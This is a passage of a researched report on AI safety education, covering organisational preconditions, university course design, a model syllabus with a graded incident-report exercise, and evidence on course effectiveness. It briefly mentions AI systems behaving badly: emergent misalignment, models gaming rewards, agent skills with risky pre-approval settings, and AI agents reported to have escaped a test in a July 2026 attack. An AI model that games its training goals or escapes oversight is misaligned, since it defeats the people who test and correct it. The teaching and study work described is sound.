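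Suppose engineers on one team report 20 recent conversations with their manager. The release date came up in 12 and a safety question in 5. In 4 of those 5, the two conflicted, and the manager kept the date each time. Counting how often he mentioned safety would make him look reasonably attentive, so a count of what he chose when safety and the schedule conflicted would be more useful for him and his boss to discuss.

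### What management must settle before training starts

A trainer can't teach staff to use powers that nobody has given them. Before the first session, executives should settle the following points in writing:

1. **Who can stop a training run or a release, and who can overrule them.** The second person's bonus should not depend on the release date.
2. **Which warning signs stop work without a debate.** Otherwise each engineer has to win the same argument again.
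3. **What evidence a release needs.** The people who want to launch should have to provide it. The schedule also needs spare time. If safety tests take three weeks and begin three weeks before the launch, nobody can act on a bad result without missing the date.
4. **How appraisals treat a delay.** An engineer who stops work for a good reason should lose nothing if the alarm turns out to be false.
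5. **Who answers a concern, and by when.** The answer should be in writing, and the employee should be able to take the matter to someone outside her own chain of managers.
6. **What staff may tell outsiders.** The rule should name assessors and regulators, give examples, and explain that the law protects some reports whatever the company's policy.
7. **Who reviews the dismissal of someone who recently raised a concern.** A person outside the employee's department should see the evidence first, and the employee should get the reasons in writing.

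Executives may be unable to agree on some of these points, particularly the first. If so, the trainer should tell staff which questions are still open. An engineer who is taught that she can stop a run, then discovers during an incident that she can't, is unlikely to try again.

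## Setting up a university course in AI safety

Universities can teach future developers before they face pressure from managers and release deadlines. Most of the courses described below focus on technical research and leave out how organisations prevent accidents. A new course could add this without dropping much other material.

### Who the course is for

The best-documented course is CS 2881R at Harvard, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak first taught in the autumn of 2025. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists prerequisites including proofs, probability, Python and an undergraduate course in machine learning. Applicants also had to complete an entry assignment, which Barak described in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), by reproducing a version of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated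 subjects. Each applicant could claim back up to $40 for computing.

In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg recalls that 274 people filled out the interest form and the class ended up with 69 students. He doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates alone, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could put up with vague instructions. Barak (2025), in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, mentions a mix of undergraduates and graduates from science, engineering and law.

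Other universities have chosen different audiences. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) describes a graduate course in Toronto for up to 60 students. It has no formal prerequisites, but its topics, which include learning theory, game theory and logic, require a good deal of mathematics. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is for master's students in computing. Carnegie Mellon's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) is a robotics seminar for graduate students and advanced undergraduates. *A template syllabus*, written mainly for law schools, assumes no knowledge of AI.

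It helps to plan the course around the work students will be doing in three years. Future researchers need practice in research, and Harvard's course is a good model for them. But the largest group of future developers is probably final-year undergraduates and master's students in computing. Most will never write a safety paper, but many will have to read a test result before a release.

### Required, elective or embedded

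An elective mostly reaches students who already care about the subject. In the student evaluation published by Harvard (2025), 22 students said they took the course as an elective and 14 said it met a departmental requirement, though probably one they could have met with another course. Google's ethics workshops are voluntary, so they have the same weakness.

Making a whole course compulsory would reach every student, but many of them would resent having to take it. Ménard and Trant suspected that compulsory safety lessons had led some chemistry students to see safety as a nuisance. A department would also need many more teachers.

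The third choice is to add AI safety modules to courses that students already take. For example, Freire's *Long-term Safety, Alignment, and Future of AI* is one lecture in an introductory course on AI applications at Emory University. Similarly, Stamos's *AI Safety Part I* (2026) is part of a Stanford course on preventing abuse of online services.

Researchers disagree about whether to teach ethics within technical courses or separately. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and recommends teaching it within technical courses, partly because students then see how it applies to their work. The paper criticises teaching engineers to build AI, social scientists to assess it and lawyers to govern it, with little contact between them. But the meta-analysis by Antes, Murphy and colleagues found that separate ethics seminars did better than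 teaching within existing courses. Weuts and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks robust evidence on which teaching methods work.

The number of students a course reaches may matter more than this dispute. Suppose a department has 400 computing students. An elective for 60 of them, at 96 hours each, takes 5,760 student hours and misses 85 per cent of the students. Three two-hour modules in required courses take 2,400 student hours and reach everyone. Students can't learn to do safety research in six hours, but that may be enough time to show them what a misleading test result looks like.

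A sensible arrangement is to combine short modules for all students with an elective for those who want more. Each module should suit the course it belongs to. A statistics course could cover rare failures, a machine-learning course could cover models that game their training goals, and a software course could include an incident report. Each module needs a question in the final exam, or the teacher will be tempted to drop it when the course runs late. Even dedicated safety courses run late. When a group exercise overran at Harvard, Barak postponed the material on catastrophic risks by three weeks.

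Departments that can't offer a full course can run something smaller. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group in which small sections meet weekly with a teaching assistant. It requires no work between meetings. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, has run similar online courses, once also called *AI Safety Fundamentals*, with set readings and facilitated discussion. Such groups are easy to start, but participants who do no work outside the meetings practise little besides discussion, and general discussion had poor results in the research on ethics courses.

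### What existing courses cover

Introduction to ML Safety, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is an early open curriculum with recorded lectures by Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the overview of catastrophic risks discussed earlier. Its eight weeks cover subjects such as making models robust to attack and monitoring them for strange behaviour. IIT Kharagpur (2026), an Indian engineering university, lists 17 topics for its spring 2026 course. The teachers define AI safety as including norms and policies, but almost all the topics are techniques, such as removing knowledge from a model or marking its output so that others can recognise it.

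The table puts each listed session, week or topic into one category by its main subject. "Technical methods" means building, testing, understanding or securing models, and "threat models" means accounts of how AI could cause harm. The shares are rough because many sessions cover more than one subject and topics may take different amounts of time.

| Course | Units counted | Technical methods | Threat models | Governance | Organisational safety | Other, including projects |
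|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2025 | 13 sessions | 31% | 38% | 8% | 0% | 23% |
| Toronto, 2026 | 12 weeks | 67% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| IIT Kharagpur, 2026 | 17 topics | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MIT reading group, spring 2026 | 8 meetings | 25% | 50% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Introduction to ML Safety | 8 weeks | 75% | 13% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

None of these five courses lists a session on safety culture, incident investigation or speaking up. Introduction to ML Safety comes closest, with a week on safety engineering that includes models of how accidents happen. Its optional reading covers high-reliability organisations and Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. A student who did all the reading would learn the theory well but get no practice in investigating an accident or reporting a hazard.

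In *Call for suggestions*, Barak hoped to learn from aviation and car safety, drug safety and nuclear arms control. In his introduction to the course, he still listed aviation as a possible subject but warned that the class would not get to many of the subjects on the list. The final schedule included lessons from software security but no session on aviation.

The start of the 2026 course looks similar. According to Windows on Theory (2026), the first six lectures were an introduction, followed by cyber capabilities, model training, self-improving AI, economics, and the grading and gaming of rewards. A teacher may discuss safety culture without scheduling it, but students are less likely to learn a skill if they never have to practise it or hand in work that uses it.

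Before each discussion in Carnegie Mellon's seminar, students write down what "safety" means in the paper they have read, and whether it applies to a single component or the whole system. This practice is worth copying because students who answer these questions every week may notice when a company tests its model thoroughly but ignores how people will use it.

### Present harms or catastrophic risks

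Teachers also have to decide how to divide time between harms that AI already causes and possible catastrophes. Those who focus on present harms can point to real victims and court cases. Their students will probably deal with such harms at work, and can check their ideas against evidence. *Trustworthy AI* (2026), a course with guest lectures on product liability and federal food programmes, leans towards present harms.

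The argument for teaching catastrophic risks is that a single catastrophe could do more damage than all the harms so far, and society might not survive to learn from it, so it can't wait for good evidence before acting. Some teachers also think other courses already cover present harms well enough. The MIT group spends a meeting on threats such as engineered diseases, cyberwarfare and AI systems that seek power, and Introduction to ML Safety explicitly emphasises long-term risks.

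Each emphasis has drawn criticism. One Harvard student found the lectures on social effects too speculative. A reader who commented on Rinberg's account worried that courses would dismiss the danger of self-improving AI and focus on short-term harms that embarrass companies. The second worry does not fit Harvard's schedule well, since Barak gave a whole session to self-improvement in both years.

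The dispute is more about predictions than about skills. An engineer who can tell which questions a test leaves unanswered, or who can get a release delayed, is useful whichever risk turns out to matter more. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of both kinds of risk, because it had real victims and involved AI agents that escaped from a test. A course can therefore cover both kinds in the first week, ask students to state how strong the evidence is for each, and then spend most of its time on methods that apply to either.

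### How to assess students

Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) assessed students mainly by having them repeat published research. For the midterm assignment, they reproduced a result from one of five papers and then changed something, such as the model or the data. One of the papers was on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up hidden traits from another model's apparently unrelated output. The final project was a paper of five to ten pages and a poster.

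Replication suits safety teaching because students learn how easily a confident claim can fail in slightly different conditions. It is also fairly easy to grade, because the teacher can compare the student's graph with the original. Rinberg valued the extra change because it made students do more than run a coding assistant on existing code, but he expected that AI tools might eventually make even this too easy. Harvard encouraged students to use these tools and expected more ambitious work in return. A teacher who does the same should also talk to students about what they hand in.

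Other courses rely less on a single project.

| Course | How teachers assess students |
|---|---|
| Toronto | Final project only |
| Carnegie Mellon | Project in three stages (60%), three programming assignments (25%), attendance (10%), paper summaries (5%) |
| IIT Kharagpur | Two exams (60%), two programming assignments (25%), random attendance checks (15%) |
| Law school template | Research project with a policy memo and pitch (60%), threat analyses (25%), participation (10%), news briefing (5%) |

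Carnegie Mellon's project stages solve a problem at Harvard, where students started their final projects in early November and handed them in about a month later. The students and Rinberg both thought this was too late. With a proposal early in the term and a report halfway through, a teacher can stop a hopeless project while there is still time to choose another.

Debates give students practice in disagreeing with an expert. They make up 35 per cent of the grade in Princeton's *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* includes a closed-book quiz in class, a simple way to check what students know without an AI assistant.

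### Teachers and speakers from AI companies

Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. The course page disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest and listed people students could contact with concerns, including some outside the course. Of the ten guest speakers on the 2025 schedule, eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two for outside research groups. Barak had also confirmed a speaker from METR. He acknowledged that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods better than those of other companies.

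The strongest complaint came from a student who wrote in the official evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted more time to question guests, and thought that putting almost every class on YouTube kept discussions from becoming controversial. This student was one of 44 respondents, and others praised the same guests for their first-hand knowledge. The complaint about recordings is still plausible, because a student who hopes to work at OpenAI may not want a video online of her criticising its staff.

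Readers of Rinberg's account disagreed too. One called the closeness to OpenAI risky. Another thought it was acceptable if the teacher made clear that many reasonable people consider AI companies highly irresponsible. This reader was more concerned that the academics most worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses.

Excluding company staff would deprive students of people who know how developers train and test their models. Disclosing company ties is necessary but doesn't give students another point of view. A course could pair each company speaker with a critic who has read the same material, and leave the last half hour of each session unrecorded. If a student's project criticises the teacher's employer, somebody else should grade it. One test for the 2026 class is whether students can discuss the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit as freely as any other case.

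A related criticism is that these courses mainly supply AI companies with staff. The MIT group's last meeting is about careers, and many projects resemble companies' own research. But Barak said he would count it as a success if graduates worked on safety anywhere, including in governments, non-profits and OpenAI's competitors. *A template syllabus* is more openly meant to build a rival workforce. Its organisers note that developers have hired some of the best technical and legal minds, and they want a similar community to work on laws and standards.

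Supplying AI companies with graduates does some good if those graduates stop dangerous releases, but it may do harm if they only help their employers look responsible. Universities could at least publish where their graduates go and teach skills that regulators and outside evaluators also need. Rinberg sees a particular role for academics in checking how well published safety results hold up, a skill equally useful to companies and their critics.

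### A twelve-week syllabus

This syllabus is for final-year undergraduates and master's students who have taken one course in machine learning. They spend three hours a week in class and an average of five outside it, for a total of 96 hours. The weekly load is close to that at Harvard, where classes lasted two and three-quarter hours and students reported about five and a half hours of other work. Tübingen's six credits would normally mean about 180 hours in Germany, so a course there could have longer projects.

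| Week | Topic | What happens in class | Hours outside class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present and future harms | Groups sort 20 claimed harms by who suffers and how strong the evidence is | 4 |
| 2 | How companies train models | Each group designs a reward, and another group looks for ways to cheat it | 5 |
| 3 | What tests can rule out | Students estimate failure rates from small samples | 5 |
| 4 | Attacks on models | Half the class attacks a small model and half defends it; projects begin | 5 |
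| 5 | Interpretability and monitoring | Students explain one wrong answer with two different methods | 5 |
| 6 | Deception and oversight | Students debate a disputed paper | 5 |
| 7 | Accidents in older industries | Students reconstruct what each person knew before the *Challenger* launch | 4 |
| 8 | Investigating an incident | Groups investigate two short cases, then receive the file for the graded report | 7 |
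| 9 | Speaking up | Students raise a concern with a "manager" and learn what the law protects | 7 |
| 10 | Laws and safety frameworks | Students check one company release against the company's own framework | 4 |
| 11 | Exam and project help | One hour of closed-book exam and two hours of help | 5 |
| 12 | Project presentations | Groups present what they could and could not reproduce | 4 |

A replication project counts for 40 per cent of the grade, the incident report for 30, the exam for 20 and the debate for 10. Three of the twelve weeks cover organisational safety, compared with none at Harvard. This leaves less room for technical depth, so the syllabus would be a poor choice for doctoral students who want to research interpretability.

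In week 8, one of the two short cases should involve bad luck and no serious fault, because if every case has a culprit, students will learn to find one even when nobody is to blame.

### The graded incident report

Students investigate an invented company, Larch, whose AI assistant answers questions about medicines. Larch's safety policy requires 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer before each release. The team was late and ran only 300. It found no dangerous answers, and a slide for the release committee was marked "Passed". In the first week after the release, users had 40,000 conversations, and a later review found dangerous answers in 60 of them.

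The file has six documents: the policy, the test report, the committee's slide, the test records of two earlier releases, some staff messages and the review. The earlier releases had 1,500 and 800 tests. In the messages, a tester asks whether the number should be 3,000. Her manager replies that they have never run the full set and it has always been fine, and she doesn't raise it again.

Each student has two weeks to write a report of up to 1,500 words, which should take about ten hours.

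| Part | Marks | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline of the release | 20 | Records what each person knew at each point, with the document that proves it | Judges early decisions by what people learned later |
| What the 300 tests showed | 20 | Calculates the range of failure rates that the result allows | Says that 300 was "too few" |
| Why the release went ahead | 25 | Notices the shrinking tests, the misleading slide and the unanswered question | Blames the manager |
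| Two recommendations | 20 | Gives each one an owner and a way to check that it works | Recommends better communication |
| The message the tester should have sent | 15 | States the problem, the decision needed and the deadline, and goes to someone who can delay the release | Hints at a concern in a group chat |

Students can calculate the upper limit on the true rate of dangerous answers by dividing 3 by the number of tests. The limit is 1 per cent with 300 tests and 0.1 per cent with 3,000.

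The review found a rate of 60 / 40,000, or 0.15 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 300 tests is 0.9985³⁰⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the clean result was quite likely even though the model was unsafe. The full test of 3,000 would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of missing the problem. The best students will mention that this assumes the test conversations resembled real ones.

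The organisational part is harder. Larch ran 1,500 tests, then 800, then 300, and nothing visibly bad happened until the third release. This is normalisation of deviance, but students earn marks for using the term only if they also show it in the records. A good answer might recommend that the slide show the number of tests required beside the number completed, and that the head of testing check this before every release.

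For the last part, the tester could have written to the chair of the release committee: "Our policy requires 3,000 test conversations, and we have run 300. The rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1 per cent. Please delay Thursday's release until we have run the rest, which will take two days, or tell me in writing who has approved an exception."

Each student then spends ten minutes explaining the report to a teacher. Anyone who can't explain the calculation loses the marks for it, whether or not an AI tool wrote it. Reading each report takes another 20 minutes, so grading a class of 60 takes 30 hours.

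Students know the assignment contains something to find, a weakness it shares with written ethics cases. Teachers could reduce this weakness by hiding a similar shortcut in the week 10 materials, without warning, and seeing who asks about it.

### Staff, computing costs and dated material

A shortage of teachers is the main obstacle. Weuts and colleagues note that many lecturers lack training in the mix of subjects these courses need. Harvard's course had a professor and four teaching assistants for fewer than 70 students, and Rinberg still spent a great deal of time on it. Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59 out of 5, the lowest of the main course ratings and slightly below the department's average.

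Sharing the work makes a course easier to run. Tübingen's course has three instructors. Toronto's is open to students elsewhere through Zoom, and is free for those at the institute's partner universities. A teacher can also use Harvard's recorded lectures or ask students to teach. In the University of Oldenburg's *Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety*, each student gives a lecture of up to two hours, though this still requires someone who knows the subject well enough to correct mistakes. The format that takes the least work may be the one-credit seminar announced by UMass AI Security and Privacy (2025), in which students attend guest talks and write two critiques. For weeks 7 to 9 of the model syllabus, a computing department could borrow someone who teaches aviation or patient safety.

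Computing costs are more manageable. Harvard reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the midterm assignment and $500 for the final project. If 69 students had formed 23 groups of three and every group had spent the full amount, the total would have been $12,650, plus up to $2,760 for the entry assignments. Most spent much less. Students also received OpenAI credits, which save money but give the company another connection to the course. The incident report needs no computing.

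Course material goes out of date quickly. Toronto's organisers warn that their topics may change during the term, and one Harvard student noted that Barak assigned papers published that same week. A drawback of assigning such new papers is that nobody has had time to find the mistakes in them. Another student complained of having to read more than 150 pages a week.

A teacher can limit the problem of outdated material by separating what changes from what doesn't. In the model syllabus, weeks 3, 7 and 8 should last for years, since the statistics and the *Challenger* accident won't change. Weeks 2, 4, 5 and 6 need new papers every year. The teacher needs to check weeks 9 and 10 just before each term, because laws can change as quickly as New York's RAISE Act did.

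## What safety and ethics courses change in students

Students usually leave a course on AI safety or computing ethics more confident about the subject and somewhat more interested in it. Few evaluators have tested whether these students have gained new skills, and fewer have checked what they do at work. There is especially little evidence on AI safety courses, so much of this section draws on evidence from ethics teaching in computing degrees.

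### Evaluated courses on AI

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course at a Japanese science and engineering university. The 35 students met once a week for three and a half hours to learn how generative models work and where they fail. They wrote no code. For the final project, each group chose a risk, identified the people it could harm, and planned a way to test for it and reduce it.

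At the end of the course, 19 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, while two said they had not achieved it at all. Another 16 students didn't answer, so the share of all 35 who felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim could be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent.

Tan and colleagues call the course effective but acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer the voluntary survey, and that the survey can't show that the course caused any gains. They had no scores from before the course and no comparison group. The final reports could have provided better evidence if outside markers had compared them with reports by similar students who had not taken the course. One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is impressive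 but is little evidence of what the other six groups learned.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an exercise in two cybersecurity courses at the University of Washington Tacoma. A "skill" is an add-on that tells an AI agent how to do a job, partly in ordinary English. Installing one gives the agent permission to act until the user removes it. Students examined three skills, each of which included a harmless piece of code; the danger was in the instructions and settings. One skill, for example, handled routine file maintenance but treated any related action as already approved. Students decided whether to approve the skill, reject it or require changes, then ran a security scanner and reconsidered their decision.

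The teachers noticed that students who found nothing wrong with the code tended to conclude that the skill was safe, which gives course planners a specific mistake to correct. The evidence that the activity corrected it is weaker, because only 11 of the 22 students completed surveys both before and after, and the surveys asked them to rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

| Task | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
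|---|---|---|
| Apply an inspection method to a skill | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Explain security concerns | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Decide what should happen before anyone installs the skill | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Asking students how confident they feel is a poor substitute for testing them. Before the activity, students felt most confident about the final decision, yet only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six of the 11 wrote that they would check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. That is a better sign of learning than the ratings, although their teacher had just spent two classes telling them to do this.

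Students had also recorded their decisions on worksheets, but Wen and colleagues did not collect these as data. The worksheets would have been an imperfect test anyway, because all three skills were risky, so a student who distrusted everything would have done well. Adding some safe skills would show whether students had become better at judging skills or only more suspicious.

*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of a much larger class at the University of Texas at Austin. The class was a general introduction to AI, with one of its 14 lectures on alignment and existential threats. At the end, about 150 people rated their current knowledge and what they thought it had been at the start. All ten ratings were higher for the end of the course than for the start, by 0.97 to 1.37 points on a five-point scale.

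Asking both questions at the end avoids the problem that beginners may not realise how little they know. But after 14 weeks on a course, people may also remember themselves as more ignorant than they were. Students who lost interest were probably also less likely to answer. The course had 788 sign-ups, and live attendance fell from 387 in the first week to 170 later. The survey doesn't measure safety learning specifically, since a student could gain on every question without learning much from the alignment lecture.

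### Graduates who take safety jobs

Several non-profits run courses to bring people into AI safety careers, which their supporters call field-building. The non-profits often judge success by the jobs that participants take afterwards. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months".

That figure is hard to interpret. *Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study* (2026), an audit of 17 such programmes by an evaluation specialist, points out that BlueDot gives no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. BlueDot also says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If a quarter of its alumni were among those people, they would make up a very large share of the field. That is possible, but BlueDot may be counting a wider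 range of jobs than readers assume.

Even a precise figure for how many graduates work on AI safety would include people who would have taken such jobs anyway. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course and 100 of them later work on AI safety. If 70 of those 100 would have done so without the course, the organisers can truthfully report that 10 per cent of graduates work on safety, but the course changed the careers of only 3 per cent. The share who would have done so anyway is probably large, because people rarely apply for an AI safety course unless the subject already interests them.

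BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 alignment course is more informative than its current advertisement because it tries to separate these groups. The organisers made 342 offers, and by early 2024 they found 123 participants (36 per cent of offers) working roughly full-time on AI safety. They estimated that 18 of these were already doing so when they were accepted. Another 85 had wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans. The organisers credited the course with the remaining 20, about 6 per cent of the people offered a place, because their applications had shown no interest in a safety career.

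The true number could be higher or lower than 20. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course, and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway, especially as public interest in AI grew rapidly after 2022. At £440 for each of the 342, the course cost about £150,000. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who newly entered the field, or £7,500 each if only the 20 are counted.

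An outside assessment of another programme, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, gives a similar figure. It estimates that the camp would turn 5 to 10 per cent of its participants into safety researchers. The lowest estimate, 1.6 per cent (4 out of 249 people), assumes that the camp produced no researchers among those who didn't answer the survey. Arb thought this was too cautious, but it shows how much the result can depend on people who don't reply.

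The 2026 audit found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Most programmes score their applicants and reject a large majority, so they could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, so a later difference in their careers would be easier to attribute to the programme.

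A single programme may be too small for this comparison. Some admit only 12 to 16 people at a time, so the audit proposes pooling results from several. Rejected applicants may also take a competing course, and the comparison would then measure the advantage of one course over another rather than over no training.

MATS, a research training programme, was one of the more open organisations in the audit. Forty-six per cent of its alumni answered its survey, and 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that committed might well have entered the field without the programme. MATS replied that its main goal is to get strong candidates into safety work sooner. That can be valuable, but showing it requires evidence of how much sooner they start, which a count of job placements doesn't provide.

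If a graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the programme has helped the graduate without adding to the field. None of the audited programmes had published evidence on whether this happens.

Course organisers who count only safety jobs also miss many of the people who matter for safety culture, such as a product engineer who delays a dangerous release because of something she learned on a course. They would still count a graduate with a safety title as a success even if he never challenged anyone.

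### Estimating the value of student programmes

The Center for AI Safety commissioned cost-effectiveness models to compare student programmes. Their unit, the "quality-adjusted research year", is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI models resist attack.

The simplest example has ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics with little relevance to safety. The programme therefore produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years. At a cost of $200,000, it produces 58 research years per million dollars. The full models also adjust for participants' ability, the topics they choose, their chance of leaving the field, and how soon they do the research.

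| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer machine-learning safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Well-funded student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| For comparison: one exceptionally able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

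The summer course most resembles a university course, and it did poorly in the modellers' estimate. Their own organisation, the Center, had run the course, so they were at least willing to publish an unflattering estimate of its work. They expected the course's replacement, the open Introduction to ML Safety curriculum, to be better value.

These numbers are forecasts built on assumptions, not measurements of what students did. The modellers said most of the inputs began as quick guesses. Adjusting for timing, productivity and people leaving the field reduced the summer course's estimated output from 340 research years to 6.4, partly because the modellers valued research 20 per cent less for each year of delay. They also acknowledged that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. The models can show which assumptions a decision depends on,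 but a university shouldn't cite them as evidence that one kind of teaching works better than another.

### Ethics modules in computing courses

Studies of ethics modules in ordinary computing courses have included larger groups than any of the AI safety evaluations above, and one compared students who took the modules with students who did not. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto added two modules to a programming course in early 2021. Students discussed apps that trace people's contacts during an epidemic, and each argued on behalf of an assigned group, such as health workers or people worried about privacy.

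*Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the team's 2022 paper, gives the results of a six-question survey, scored out of 42, on students' interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them.

| | 217 students with the modules | 624 students without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Average score after | 32.4 | 28.2 |
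| Change | +4.3 | +0.3 |

Scores rose by 3.9 points more in the taught group than in the untaught group. The standard deviation was between 6 and 7 points, so this is a medium effect size of about 0.6. This is the best evidence in this section that teaching caused a change, because the two groups started with nearly the same score and the untaught group's score barely changed.

The comparison is still imperfect. Horton's team did not assign students at random, and the group without the ethics classes was taking a different programming course. That group also had a higher proportion of women and of students who were the first in their families to enter higher education. In addition, students who have just spent two classes on ethics may feel they ought to report more interest in it.

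The Toronto team later studied students who had taken such modules in several courses. In an abstract listed in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, they conclude that more modules are not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. This is encouraging for departments with little spare teaching time, but it doesn't mean a few modules are enough to teach a difficult skill.

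*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, found smaller changes at Northeastern University in the United States. In autumn 2021, philosophers taught modules of at most two classes in five computing courses. They wanted to counter beliefs they often met among students, such as that technology is a neutral tool or that ethical problems can be left to the legal department. Of the 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both before and after the modules, and the study had no comparison group of students who weren't taught them.

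| Statement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from several disciplines to address moral concerns | 4.54 | 4.61 |
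| Check question: before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last question served as a check. An ethics module can't change how sure someone was before university, so the answer should have stayed the same. Instead it rose by 0.08 points, as much as the statement about moral implications and slightly more than the one about other disciplines. Those two results could therefore be noise or a general drift towards agreement. Only the first and third statements changed significantly more than the check question.

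The researchers suggest that the five-point scale was too coarse, since many students had already chosen the most extreme answer. For example, 64 per cent already strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of their choices. A finer scale might have shown a larger shift, but it is just as likely that these students had little left to learn on this point. Like most of the AI researchers in Field's survey, they may not need a course to persuade them to care.

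After the modules, students agreed that they had become better at noticing ethical issues, more motivated to address them and better able to find help, with average ratings of around 4 out of 5. They were not agreeing with everything, because the statement that the modules had improved their programming averaged 2.58. Still, these ratings should not be treated as proof of skill, because students could easily tell which improvements an ethics teacher would hope for, and because the 2010 study of research-conduct courses showed possible overconfidence.

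### A few classes against a whole degree

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students through their degrees and found that their concern for public welfare fell. Their teaching may not explain the whole decline, since students also get older and closer to needing a job. But the finding is a reason not to judge a programme by a survey taken just after a good class.

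At Northeastern, two full sessions of a module lasted three hours and 20 minutes in total, or about 0.2 per cent of the class time in a degree with 1,500 hours of classes. In their other classes, students may learn from what earns marks that a good engineer delivers a fast and accurate program and leaves its consequences to somebody else, even if no teacher says so.

Cech's finding also makes before-and-after studies harder to interpret. Suppose students' concern for the public averages 4.0 out of 5 at the start of a degree and would normally fall to 3.6 by the end, but falls only to 3.8 among students who take good ethics modules. A researcher who surveyed only those students would conclude that their concern had declined and the modules had failed. A researcher who compared them with students who had not taken the modules would find a benefit of 0.2. The normal decline hardly matters in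 a study lasting a few weeks, but an evaluation covering a whole degree could reach the wrong conclusion without a comparison group.

A single safety or ethics course can teach students specific skills, such as working out what a test result does not establish, even if the rest of their programme teaches different priorities. It is less likely to change what they think their profession values. That would require the teachers of ordinary technical courses to take part. For example, a machine-learning lecturer could give marks for reporting a model's failures and deduct them for hiding a bad result to make a graph look better.

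Researchers disagree about how much computing staff need to be involved in ethics modules. A team at Harvard considered it crucial for them to help design the modules and attend them. Kopec and colleagues argue that a programme can succeed largely without this, because theirs did. Their study only weakly supports this claim, because they did not compare modules with more and less staff involvement, and they measured success within two weeks of the last session. Students may pay more attention to the lecturer who grades their code than to a visiting philosopher, just as the factory workers in Zohar's experiments took their cue from their supervisors.

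### From the classroom to the workplace

Kirkpatrick's four levels make it easier to compare what these researchers measured. In the table, attitudes count as learning, as they did in the aviation reviews, and students' estimates of their own knowledge count as weaker evidence.

| Work | Comparison | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | None | Reaction, with self-reported learning |
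| Wen and colleagues | The same students' earlier answers | Mostly self-reported learning |
| Biswas and colleagues | Students' memories of what they knew before | Reaction, with self-reported learning |
| BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 course | Participants' earlier career plans | Career choices, which are only loosely related to behaviour at work |
| Center for AI Safety models | Assumed outcomes without each programme | None, because they are forecasts |
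| Toronto, 2022 | 624 untaught students | Learning, in the form of attitudes and confidence |
| Kopec and colleagues | The same students' earlier answers | Learning, in the form of attitudes |
| Cech, 2014 | The same students' earlier answers | Attitudes over a degree, without testing one particular course |
| Toronto, 2024 | Students with and without modules | Behaviour at work, mostly as students described it |

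None of these studies measured whether accidents fell or products became less harmful. BlueDot tracked where people later worked, but not whether they reported hazards there. Kopec and colleagues suggest lasting effects but acknowledge that only long-term studies could confirm them.

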